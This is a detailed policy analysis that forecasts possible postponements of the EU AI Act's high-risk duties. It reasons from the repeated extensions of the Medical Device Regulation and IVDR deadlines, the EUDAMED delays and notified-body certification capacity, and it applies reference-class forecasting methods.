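# Forecasting delays in AI regulation from the record of the EU Medical Device Regulation

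## The two laws and the method of forecasting from past cases

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is the European Union's law on the safety of medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers. The EU adopted it in 2017 alongside the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers diagnostic tests, and has since given manufacturers more time to comply several times. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest product duties cover "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants and AI inside medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties for the first time, to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another.

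Whether the new dates will hold matters to every company that sells such systems in Europe. The medical device record is a natural source of evidence because lawmakers built both laws on the same template. But the laws also differ in ways relevant to delay, and one record is a weak basis for a prediction. Using the record requires some knowledge of EU product law and a method for reasoning from past cases to a new one.

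### How EU product law works

The template, called the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes it as a set of reference provisions that lawmakers apply to each product law so that the rules are similar across products. The European Commission's official handbook to the system is *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022).

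The law sets general requirements for a product such as an infusion pump. The pump must perform as intended, and its benefits must outweigh its remaining risks. Harmonised standards give the technical detail, such as how to test the alarm. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then cites each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company without one must use its own evidence to show that the pump meets the law's general requirements, and it cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

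Someone then has to check the pump, a step that EU law calls conformity assessment. For simple products, the manufacturer does this itself. For riskier ones, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. The procedure for authorising one is called designation. All member states accept a notified body's certificate, an arrangement that the consultancy Mesopartner sums up as "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". After the assessment, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the pump and may sell it anywhere in the EU. National authorities also spot-check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance.

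Standards often arrive late. Ashton reports that the Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the standards system drew attention to slow delivery, and that product laws increasingly include a fallback called common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts itself. Industry groups broadly prefer to keep setting standards themselves. A political deal of June 2026 on two packages of product laws lets the Commission skip the request to the standards bodies only "as a measure of last resort", and this power expires after 48 months.

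A product law also has several dates. It enters into force soon after publication, but most companies' duties start only on the application date, which lawmakers usually set a few years later to give everyone time to prepare. The MDR entered into force in May 2017 and has applied since May 2021. After the application date, a transition period may let companies keep selling products approved under the old rules. A medical device sold this way is called a legacy device.

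The Council and the Parliament set all these dates before anyone knows how the preparation will go, and they control very little of that preparation. Committees of technical experts write the standards. National authorities and the Commission assess would-be notified bodies, which then have to find and train their own staff.

### What the two laws share

The EU passed the MDR after a series of scandals. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for several years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women around the world. Certain metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the MDR and IVDR traces these failures to insufficient clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies, inconsistent reporting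 by manufacturers after sale and poor coordination between member states. Three directives from the 1990s governed the field at the time, and their imprecise wording had let countries designate and monitor notified bodies in different ways. The MDR and IVDR replaced these directives, requiring more evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. Notified bodies therefore had more work to do per device, and they all had to be designated again before they could certify devices under the new laws.

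The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and a system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the MDR, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product under those laws can also be high-risk. Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of suitable quality, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give clear instructions to those who deploy the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and the CE marking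 before selling the system.

| Part of the law | MDR | AI Act, high-risk systems | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | General wording, with detail in harmonised standards | The same | Yes |
| Fallback for missing standards | Common specifications | The same | Yes |
| Marking and later checks | CE marking, national market surveillance | The same | Yes |
| Who checks before sale | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | For most Annex III uses, the provider itself; for Annex I products, whoever the product law names | In part |
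| Earlier EU law on the same products | Three directives | None specific to AI | No |
| Products already on sale | Legacy devices may stay until the transition period ends | Existing systems stay outside the duties until their design changes significantly | No |

The lower half of the table matters most for a forecast. A shortage of notified bodies can delay nearly the whole market for higher-risk devices, whereas most Annex III providers never need one. The treatment of existing products differs even more. When an MDR transition period ends, a hospital can lose a device it has used for years, and the European Commission gives the risk of shortages as one of the reasons for the repeated extensions. Most existing AI systems face no such deadline under the AI Act. According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, systems on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design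 changes significantly, except that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The risk of losing products already in use, one of the strongest arguments for postponing the medical device dates, is therefore a much weaker argument for AI.

### The inside view and the outside view

The method for learning from such a record goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency, distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

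In planning, this leads to what they named the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own deadlines. Buehler et al. (1994) describe the state of mind behind it, in which people are fairly pessimistic about their predictions in general but optimistic about the task in front of them.

Projects run late partly because many things must all go right. A building goes up on time only if materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A product law's timetable similarly depends on dozens of standards and designations all being ready. Planners who sense the problem tend to add a margin, but Kahneman and Tversky warn that it is rarely big enough, because planners stay anchored to the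 first date. The AI Act's new dates are 16 and 12 months after the old ones. Unless the negotiators based them on a new estimate of when the standards would be ready, these extensions are margins of the same kind.

Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later gave the two approaches their current names, the inside view and the outside view, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They blame overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios. The outside view starts from the record of comparable cases. Their standard example is a team Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately guessed that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. About 40% had never finished, and the rest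 had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given a guess in line with everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish.

The story is memorable partly because the prediction was so accurate, but Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the accuracy was "surely a fluke". In general, the outside view shows only roughly where the answer lies, but with well-chosen past cases that can be enough to reveal that the plan is nowhere near it. The outside view supplies what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the one to make when all you know about a case is its category. Facts specific to the case then justify moving away from that baseline.

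How far to move is a question with a formula. Kahneman and Tversky propose to pull the intuitive estimate back towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the forecaster's hunches are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The report concedes that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically. It is also hard to apply to new laws, because hardly anyone keeps a record of past predictions from which to calculate ρ.

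### From road projects to laws

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned these ideas into reference class forecasting, a method for public works. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class for British road budgets held 172 completed projects. Half of all roads could be expected to overrun by more than 15%, so a planner who accepts a 50% risk of overrun budgets £115 million for a road estimated at £100 million. A planner who accepts only a 20% risk budgets £132 million.

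In *Delusions of Success*, a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2003) also argues that honest optimism is not the whole problem, and that they underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts by people who want a venture to start. Something similar could happen in lawmaking, where negotiators may agree to an early date they privately doubt because it signals resolve or helps to close a deal. The outside view works for both causes because it uses only what happened in past cases. It is less effective at getting people to act on its forecasts, because a promoter who benefits from an unrealistic date has no reason to adopt a better one.

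The same routine works for time. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, collected 25 completed road projects and measured each delay as a share of the planned duration. Counting from the earliest official estimate, a planner needed to add 26% to the schedule for an even chance of finishing on time and 75% for an 80% chance. If an agency in January 2026 plans to open a road 40 months later, in May 2029, the even-chance date is 40 × 1.26, or about 50 months away, in March 2030. The 80% date is 40 × 1.75, or 70 months away, in November 2031. By the time a project was ready for tender, the two additions were only 8% and 26%, so a forecast should be updated as the date approaches. The average delay at the earliest stage was 58%, more than twice the median of 26%, because a few projects ran extremely late.

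An EU law starts to apply on its set date, even if preparations are unfinished, unless legislators agree on an amendment in time. A road project that runs into trouble, by contrast, opens late without anyone deciding to delay it. The road planner therefore needed only one distribution, but someone forecasting a law's delay needs to estimate both the chance that legislators will move the date and the likely length of the delay if they do. The estimate of that chance should start from a base rate, the share of past cases in which the date moved.

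The forecast depends on which past cases go into the reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science", and Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The MDR and IVDR are close relatives of the AI Act, but they are only two cases, and the same institutions amended both for overlapping reasons. A class of all EU laws with fixed dates would be large, but it would include many laws that need neither standards nor certifiers.

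### Four outcomes that a forecast must keep apart

"Will the date hold?" is too loose a question, because a date can hold on paper while the law does little.

The simplest outcome is postponement, where legislators amend the law so that the duties start later. The AI Omnibus moved the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months from the date first enacted. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission's original proposal linked the start of the duties to readiness, and that the legislators replaced it with fixed dates. Under the original proposal, even a postponement would have been hard to measure.

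The rules can also take effect on time while the standards or certifiers are missing. Companies must then meet all their duties without the usual means of showing that they do. This is already true of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which have applied since August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had still not requested any harmonised standards for them. A voluntary code of practice fills some of the gap, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

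Legislators can also keep the date but cut the duties or narrow the set of products they cover. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, also eased requirements for certain categories of business. A forecaster who records only the new date misses these cuts. A further proposal of December 2025, mainly about simplifying the MDR and IVDR, would also amend the AI Act's Annex I, the list of product laws that brings AI in medical devices within the high-risk rules. A change to that list could relieve a manufacturer of duties without changing the date of 2 August 2028.

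The last possible outcome is that the duties take effect on time and unchanged, but nobody enforces them. This is the hardest outcome to observe because no amendment or missing document marks it. Ashton gives a rough baseline for EU product law in general. Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, a level the Commission calls "insufficient", and customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 as parcels from online shops multiplied. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods, took effect in December 2024. In a sweep of online listings, with results published in July 2025, only 52% of listings gave the required manufacturer information.

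## How the medical device dates moved, amendment by amendment

Postponement is the easiest of these outcomes to trace, because moving a fixed date requires a legal act and the EU publishes every such act. Between December 2019 and July 2024, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, moved dates in the MDR or the IVDR five times. The first time they used a corrigendum, a notice for correcting errors in a published law, and the other four times they passed an amending regulation.

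The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR itself, was due to apply from 26 May 2020, and the IVDR from 26 May 2022. Under both laws, a manufacturer that already held a notified body's certificate under the old directives could keep selling the product until the certificate expired, or late May 2024 at the latest. A manufacturer that had never needed a certificate got no extra time, which turned out to be a serious gap. Both laws sort products into risk classes, from I to III for devices (a sticking plaster is class I, a pacemaker class III) and from A to D for tests. Both also require a notified body for many products that manufacturers used to declare compliant on their own, so the maker of a reusable surgical instrument, for example, would have needed a certificate on the first day.

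In *Deadline extension for medical devices*, published before the first deadline, the German think tank cep already considered a shortage of notified bodies certain and thought these class I devices would be hit hardest. On 27 December 2019 the EU gave such devices four more years, until 26 May 2024, through the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) in the Official Journal of the European Union. Most of the corrigendum fixes real drafting errors, such as a reference to Annex VII that should have been to Annex VI. Some members of the European Parliament complained of a "procedural disruption", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU Medical Devices Regulation* (2019), but Parliament adopted the text anyway. They had a point, since adding four years does not correct a drafting error. Because the extension was made by corrigendum, a forecaster who counts only amending regulations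 will miss it.

### The four extensions

On 3 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Commission proposed postponing the MDR's application date by a year, and the change became law three weeks later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020), known as Regulation 2020/561, moved the date to 26 May 2021. Lawmakers reasoned that authorities, hospitals and manufacturers were very unlikely to manage a complex new law during the outbreak. They left the end of the transition period at 26 May 2024, so manufacturers of existing devices got no extra time to replace their old certificates.

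The IVDR's dates moved next. The law raised the share of diagnostic tests that needed a notified body from about 8% under the old directive to about 80%. The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2021) that moving the application date by a year would not solve the problem, because there were too few notified bodies and the work had to be spread over a longer period. The European Parliament and Council agreed, and under their *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2022), or 2022/112, only new tests and the simplest existing ones still had to comply from 26 May 2022. Existing tests that needed a notified body for the first time got later dates: May 2025 for class D, the riskiest; May 2026 for class C; and May 2027 for class B and sterile class A. Tests with an old certificate got one more year, to May 2025, partly so that the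 MDR and IVDR transition periods would not end on the same day.

Hospitals that make tests for their own use also got more time. Most of the conditions they must meet moved from May 2022 to May 2024, but the duty to show that no equivalent test on the market would meet their patients' needs moved to May 2028. Lawmakers reasoned that hospitals could not judge this until they had a complete overview of the approved tests on sale, so they set the date a year after the end of the last extended transition period.

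By January 2023 the MDR's transition period also looked too short. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2023), or 2023/607, extended it to 31 December 2027 for class III devices and most class IIb implants, and to 31 December 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a device had to keep meeting the old directive, undergo no significant change in design or purpose, and pose no unacceptable risk. By 26 May 2024, the old deadline for having a new certificate, the manufacturer needed a quality management system and had to have applied to a notified body for the certificate. It also needed a signed agreement with the notified body by 26 September 2024. Makers of custom-made class III implants, who had never needed a notified body, got until 26 May 2026 on similar terms. Lawmakers also abolished the "sell-off" date, after which distributors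 would have had to discard legacy devices still in the supply chain.

In July 2024, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) again postponed the IVDR's transition dates for tests, each by 31 months, and attached conditions like those for devices. It also moved the hospitals' duty to look for an equivalent test to 31 December 2030. The first transition periods of both laws now end on 31 December 2027 and the next ones a year later, an overlap that lawmakers had tried to avoid in 2022.

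### Slippage by device class

The table measures each delay in whole months, from the first date lawmakers enacted to the latest date in the four amending regulations. Where the first date is May 2024, it refers to the last day an old certificate could be valid.

| Products | First date | Later dates | Slippage (months) | Reasons stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MDR** | | | | |
| New devices, and class I devices that need no notified body | May 2020 | May 2021 | 12 | Pandemic |
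| Class III and most class IIb implants with an old certificate | May 2024 | Dec 2027 | 43 | Too few notified bodies, unprepared manufacturers |
| Other devices with an old certificate | May 2024 | Dec 2028 | 55 | The same |
| Class I devices that newly need a notified body | May 2020 | May 2024, Dec 2028 | 103 | None in the corrigendum, then the same |
| Custom-made class III implants | May 2020 | May 2021, May 2026 | 72 | Pandemic, then too few notified bodies |
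| **IVDR** | | | | |
| New tests, and non-sterile class A tests | May 2022 | None | 0 | |
| Tests with an old certificate | May 2024 | May 2025, Dec 2027 | 43 | Pandemic and too few notified bodies, then too few notified bodies |
| Class D tests that newly need a notified body | May 2022 | May 2025, Dec 2027 | 67 | The same |
| Class C tests that newly need a notified body | May 2022 | May 2026, Dec 2028 | 79 | The same |
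| Class B and sterile class A tests that newly need a notified body | May 2022 | May 2027, Dec 2029 | 91 | The same |

"The MDR delay" can therefore mean 12 months or 103, depending on the product. Lawmakers gave lower-risk products the longest delays because they wanted notified bodies to assess the higher-risk ones first.

For the AI Act, the rows on new products are the closest match, because its dates are application dates and it exempts most systems already on sale. Those rows show one delay of 12 months and one date that did not change, a record that looks mild. But it may understate the risk of delay for the AI Act. Lawmakers could keep the IVDR's application date because they could relieve the pressure by giving existing tests more time. The AI Act leaves little room for such relief, so if standards or certifiers are late again, the obvious option is to move the application date itself.

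None of the amendments changed the dates from which devices must carry a unique identifier on their labels: May 2021 for implants and class III devices, May 2023 for classes IIa and IIb, and May 2025 for class I. Most of the MDR's rules on monitoring and reporting problems after sale, which also apply to legacy devices, were delayed only once, from May 2020 to May 2021, together with the application date. Manufacturers can print a label or report an incident without waiting for a notified body, which is probably why lawmakers did not delay either duty when they extended the transition periods.

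### How quickly the changes passed, and how late they came

The next table gives two intervals for each change. The first runs from the proposal to publication in the Official Journal, and the second from publication to the main deadline that the change replaced. For the corrigendum, the first interval starts on the date of the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), the text the member states put forward. The publication dates for 2020 and 2023 come from European Sources Online (2020) and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023), two services that track EU law.

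| Change | Proposed | Published | Days to publication | Deadline replaced | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum | 25 Nov 2019 | 27 Dec 2019 | 32 | 26 May 2020 | 151 |
| 2020/561 | 3 Apr 2020 | 24 Apr 2020 | 21 | 26 May 2020 | 32 |
| 2022/112 | 14 Oct 2021 | 28 Jan 2022 | 106 | 26 May 2022 | 118 |
| 2023/607 | 6 Jan 2023 | 20 Mar 2023 | 73 | 26 May 2024 | 433 |
| 2024/1860 | 23 Jan 2024 | 9 July 2024 | 168 | 26 May 2025 | 321 |

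Each extension took less than six months to pass and met little resistance. Parliament approved the first IVDR extension by 687 votes to 6 and adopted the Commission's text, according to the European Parliament's *Transitional provisions for certain in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2021). The Commission skipped a separate impact assessment in 2021 and 2023. The main hurdle was therefore getting the Commission to propose a delay, after which companies could be fairly confident of getting one.

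Warning times lengthened after 2020, from about a month to 433 days in 2023. The 2023 figure is somewhat misleading, though, because old certificates lasted at most five years and many expired well before the final deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2023) counts 3,509 certificates that expired between May 2021 and December 2022. The extension came after these had expired, and it revived a certificate only if the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date or a national authority had intervened.

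The Commission had not proposed changing the first application date of either the MDR or the IVDR one year before that date. For the IVDR, six political groups in Parliament asked the Commission for an urgent proposal on 11 May 2021, health ministers did the same on 15 June, and the Commission made one four months later. The AI Act's first new date, 2 December 2027, is now about a year away. On this record, the absence of a formal proposal now would be weak evidence of whether the date will hold, and calls from ministers or members of Parliament are the earlier signal.

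### What the pandemic explains

When the European Commission proposed the first IVDR extension, it called limited notified body capacity "the main challenge". But in the preamble to the 2023 regulation, lawmakers attributed that extension to the pandemic and gave no other cause. If COVID-19 did explain all the medical device delays, they would be of little use for forecasting delays to the AI Act, because a pandemic is not a feature of EU product law.

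The reasons stated in each act roughly show how much of the delay was due to the pandemic. Only the 2020 regulation rests mainly on the pandemic, and it delayed the MDR's application date by 12 months but gave legacy devices no extra time. The corrigendum, which gave class I devices 48 months, came before the pandemic. The 2022 regulation had mixed causes. Travel restrictions kept notified bodies from inspecting factories, and hospitals and authorities were busy with the outbreak, but lawmakers had chosen in 2017 to increase tenfold the share of tests needing a notified body. In 2023 the European Commission blamed a shortage of notified bodies and unprepared manufacturers, and wrote that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had "exacerbated" the situation. The 2024 regulation does not mention COVID-19.

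Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because lawmakers write them to justify urgent action and a crisis makes a good justification. The European Commission also found in its 2025 evaluation that work on the pandemic held back the MDR for years afterwards and, indirectly, the IVDR too. But even if the pandemic delayed everyone by two full years, which is a generous assumption, 19 of the 43 months of delay for class III devices remain unexplained, as do 67 of the 91 for class B tests. Most of the recorded delay has structural causes, mainly that the notified bodies could not meet the demand for certificates.

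The 2020 delay still belongs in the record, even though its cause was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky observed that in a building project each particular mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is not small. Another pandemic before December 2027 is improbable, but a war, a trade dispute or a change of political priorities could also delay a deadline.

### EUDAMED, the late database

Lawmakers can claim that the shortage of notified bodies is partly out of their hands, because these bodies are independent organisations. But the Commission itself has to build EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. Manufacturers are supposed to use it to register themselves and their products, notified bodies to enter their certificates, and authorities to enter the results of their checks.

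Under the original MDR, EUDAMED was due to be fully working on 26 May 2020. If it was not, the duties tied to it would start six months after the Commission announced that the whole system worked. The expected date later moved to 2022 and then to 2024. The condition turned out to be badly designed, because one unfinished part could hold up all the others. By mid-2024 developers had completed four of EUDAMED's seven electronic systems and expected to finish two more that year, but the one for clinical studies was far behind because its requirements were complex.

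The 2024 regulation therefore allowed each module to become mandatory separately, six months after its own announcement. The expected date still slipped. In July 2024 the Romanian medicines and devices regulator, ANMDMR (2024), told companies that mandatory use of the finished modules would begin at the end of 2025. The date turned out to be 28 May 2026, six years after the original one, and it covered four modules: one for companies and other "actors", one for devices, one for notified bodies and certificates, and one for market surveillance. As of December 2025, the European Commission planned to release the module for incident reports later and was still developing the one for clinical studies. The delay was only partial, since three modules had been open for voluntary use since 2020 or 2021 and had more than 85,000 users.

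The clinical module is delaying another duty. When a company tests a device on patients in several countries, the MDR provides for a single coordinated assessment. This was to become compulsory for all member states on 26 May 2027, but will now become compulsory five years after the Commission announces that the clinical module works. Developers were still building the module in December 2025, so the duty cannot start before December 2030.

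Most of this delay happened without a vote, because the duties did not apply until the system was ready. The Commission's first proposal for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties had a similar trigger, but legislators replaced it with fixed dates. Fixed dates can also be postponed, but legislators have to do that publicly, by amending the law.

### The revision of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to change the substance of both laws, in COM(2025) 1023. *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report from the Council of the European Union, summarises the case for the proposal, which is that the laws have structural problems "which remain unsolved by extensions of transition periods".

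The most important change for notified bodies is that certificates, which now last five years at most and must then be renewed, would generally have no end date under the proposal. Notified bodies would still review them periodically. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because the rules also apply in Northern Ireland, lists many other changes. Reusable surgical instruments and some software would move to a lower risk class. Simple products with a long record, such as sutures and dental fillings, would face lighter requirements, and new kinds of device that meet an unmet need would get a faster route to market. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents, except for deaths, serious deterioration in a patient's health and public health threats, which would keep their shorter deadlines. The proposal would also limit how far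 the AI Act applies to medical devices. The expected savings are €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

In June 2026 member states broadly supported the plan but had doubts about several parts, including lower fees for small manufacturers, which could weaken the finances of notified bodies. Parliament was then aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, and the UK government expected final adoption in the second quarter of that year. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text. The full Parliament will now vote earlier than planned, in December 2026, according to *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de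 los reglamentos*, published by the Spanish medical news outlet Redacción Médica on 25 November 2026. The member states have their own position, and the TÜV-Verband responded to it in *Medizinprodukte* by warning that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. The TÜV-Verband represents German certifiers, who earn their living from such checks.

Even at this faster pace, Parliament will have needed about a year to reach a first vote, and it must still agree on a final text with the Council. The slowest of the four extensions took less than half that time from proposal to publication. When a deadline is close, postponing it is much faster than revising the law. A postponed duty can also be deleted before it ever applies. Hospitals' duty to show that no equivalent test is on the market was due to start in 2022, but lawmakers postponed it to 2028 and then to the end of 2030, and the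 revision would now delete it.

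## Certification capacity: designation times, queues and output

Lawmakers blamed most of the medical device extensions mainly on a shortage of notified bodies. The EU counted applications and certificates as that shortage developed, and simple arithmetic on the counts available in 2022 could have predicted that manufacturers would miss the May 2024 deadline. Delays to the AI Act are harder to predict this way because it has no comparable counts yet and most high-risk AI systems will never need a notified body.

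### How the EU counts certificates

The main figures come from surveys of the notified bodies. The Commission collected the data from February 2021 to October 2022, then hired a team led by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which ran 20 more rounds between April 2023 and March 2026. The institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the results of the last round, which run to 28 February 2026. The team asked each body for running totals since its designation, with a short set of questions every two months and a longer one every four. All the bodies answered in 18 of the 20 rounds. In the other two, in mid-2023, about 70% and 56% replied, and the team reused the missing bodies' earlier figures.

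| Survey date | MDR applications | MDR certificates | IVDR applications | IVDR certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 249 | 7 |
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 | 648 | 125 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 822 | 268 |
| June 2023 | 13,177 | 3,899 | 1,155 | 500 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 1,747 | 940 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 3,083 | 1,779 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 3,418 | 2,318 |

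A second source is the yearly survey by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* covers 41 of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR, and those 41 issue about four-fifths of MDR certificates. It also shows that the number of designated bodies grew slowly. Under the MDR, the number rose from 18 in 2020 to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Under the IVDR, it rose from 4 in 2020 to only 7 in 2022 and 19 in 2025.

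The number of bodies is a poor measure of capacity. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the two laws, while 33 had issued fewer than 300, and the median was 68. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of MDR bodies rose by 39%, but monthly output roughly tripled, from about 150 certificates in mid-2022 to about 480 in the spring of 2024. Most of the growth in output probably came from established bodies that hired staff and got used to the new rules, since a new body starts with very few files.

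### How long designation takes

According to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation, designating a notified body took an average of 1,041 days from application under the MDR (median 1,022) and 1,166 days under the IVDR (median 1,296).

Lawmakers originally left three years between the MDR's entry into force and its application date. A body that applied for designation on the first day allowed and took the average time would have been designated at the end of March 2020, about eight weeks before the original application date. Only then could it have started to review devices, and a review usually takes more than a year. The original timetable therefore worked only for bodies that got through designation much faster than average.

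The two slowest steps come after a joint team of Commission and national experts has examined the applicant, and the team takes part in neither. In one, the applicant plans how to correct the faults and the national authority checks and approves the plan. This takes a median of 245 days under the MDR. In the other, the authority uses the experts' opinion on that plan to reach a decision, which takes a median of 197 days. Most of the faults concern the applicant's procedures and resources, and the number that assessors raise varies widely between countries.

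Recorded designation times have fallen. Among bodies that have completed designation, the most recent applicants took 745 days for the MDR and 686 for the IVDR. These figures probably understate how long designation now takes, because they exclude slower applicants from the same period that are still waiting. In October 2025, authorities had 12 MDR and 6 IVDR applications pending.

A designation also covers only certain types of device. The Commission found that MDR bodies had obtained 92% of the device codes they applied for, but few of them cover certain highly complex products, such as active implants. A body that wants to add a type later must repeat the whole procedure, and authorities had completed only three of nine such requests. A manufacturer of an unusual device may therefore have far fewer than 52 bodies to choose from.

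### What a simple projection would have shown

In October 2022 manufacturers had 19 months left to replace their old certificates. Under the directives they had held about 25,000. The simplest forecast takes the rate of the previous six months and extends it to May 2024:

(1,990 − 1,069) ÷ 6 ≈ 154 certificates a month

1,990 + 19 × 154 ≈ 4,900 certificates by May 2024

That is about a fifth of 25,000. To replace them all in time, the notified bodies would have had to issue about 1,200 certificates a month, eight times as many as they were issuing. At their actual pace they would have finished in 2035.

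The bodies issued more certificates than projected. They had issued 6,978 by the end of February 2024 and 8,900 by the end of June, which puts the figure for late May at about 8,400. The projection was about 40% too low because it assumed that capacity would stop growing. It was still right about the deadline, since 8,400 is only a third of 25,000. Projecting the IVDR's April to October 2022 rate in the same way gives about 1,000 certificates by May 2025, which is also about 40% below the actual figure of about 1,700.

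The figure of 25,000 is rounded, and it overstates the need because manufacturers dropped some products instead of recertifying them. The result would hold even if only 15,000 old certificates had needed replacing. Notified bodies would still have had to issue about 685 a month from October 2022, and their best four-month period on record, in mid-2025, averaged about 670 a month.

By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, about one for every three old certificates, although one application can lead to more than one certificate. In the latest survey, 62% of notified bodies report that a new certificate for a company's quality management system takes 13 to 18 months from contract signing. Where the body must also assess a product's documentation, 51% give the same range and 31% give 19 to 24 months. Signing the contract usually takes up to two months. A manufacturer that had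 not applied by early 2023 was therefore unlikely to have a certificate by May 2024, however many notified bodies there were.

Applications predicted the number of certificates better than the certification rate did. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 8,900 certificates by June 2024, 20 months later. Over the same lag, the 13,177 applications filed by June 2023 were close to the 12,177 certificates issued by February 2025. The match is partly luck, because both totals include changes to existing certificates, and it broke down after applications surged in 2024. Manufacturers had filed 25,987 applications by June 2024, but notified bodies had issued only 18,010 certificates 20 months later.

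Anyone with the April 2022 count could have foreseen the failure even earlier, nine months before the Commission proposed an extension. The rate between September 2021 and April 2022 was about 81 certificates a month, which gives roughly 3,100 by the deadline. This projection shows that the deadline could not hold without removing a large share of devices from the market, but not what lawmakers would do about the shortfall. In principle, the EU could have let the certificates lapse or relaxed the requirements for new ones, though lawmakers had already shown in 2019 and 2022 that they preferred to give more time.

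### What the counts leave out

Certificate totals do not show how many devices have been certified. A quality management certificate covers how a company designs and makes its products and may apply to many of them, while some high-risk devices also need a product certificate. The totals also include repeats. By February 2026, only 9,664 certificates, slightly more than half the total, were first-time certificates. The rest were presumably new versions issued after a change or a renewal. The bodies had issued only about 5,300 first-time certificates by late May 2024, so the headline figure of 8,400 makes the transition look further along than it was.

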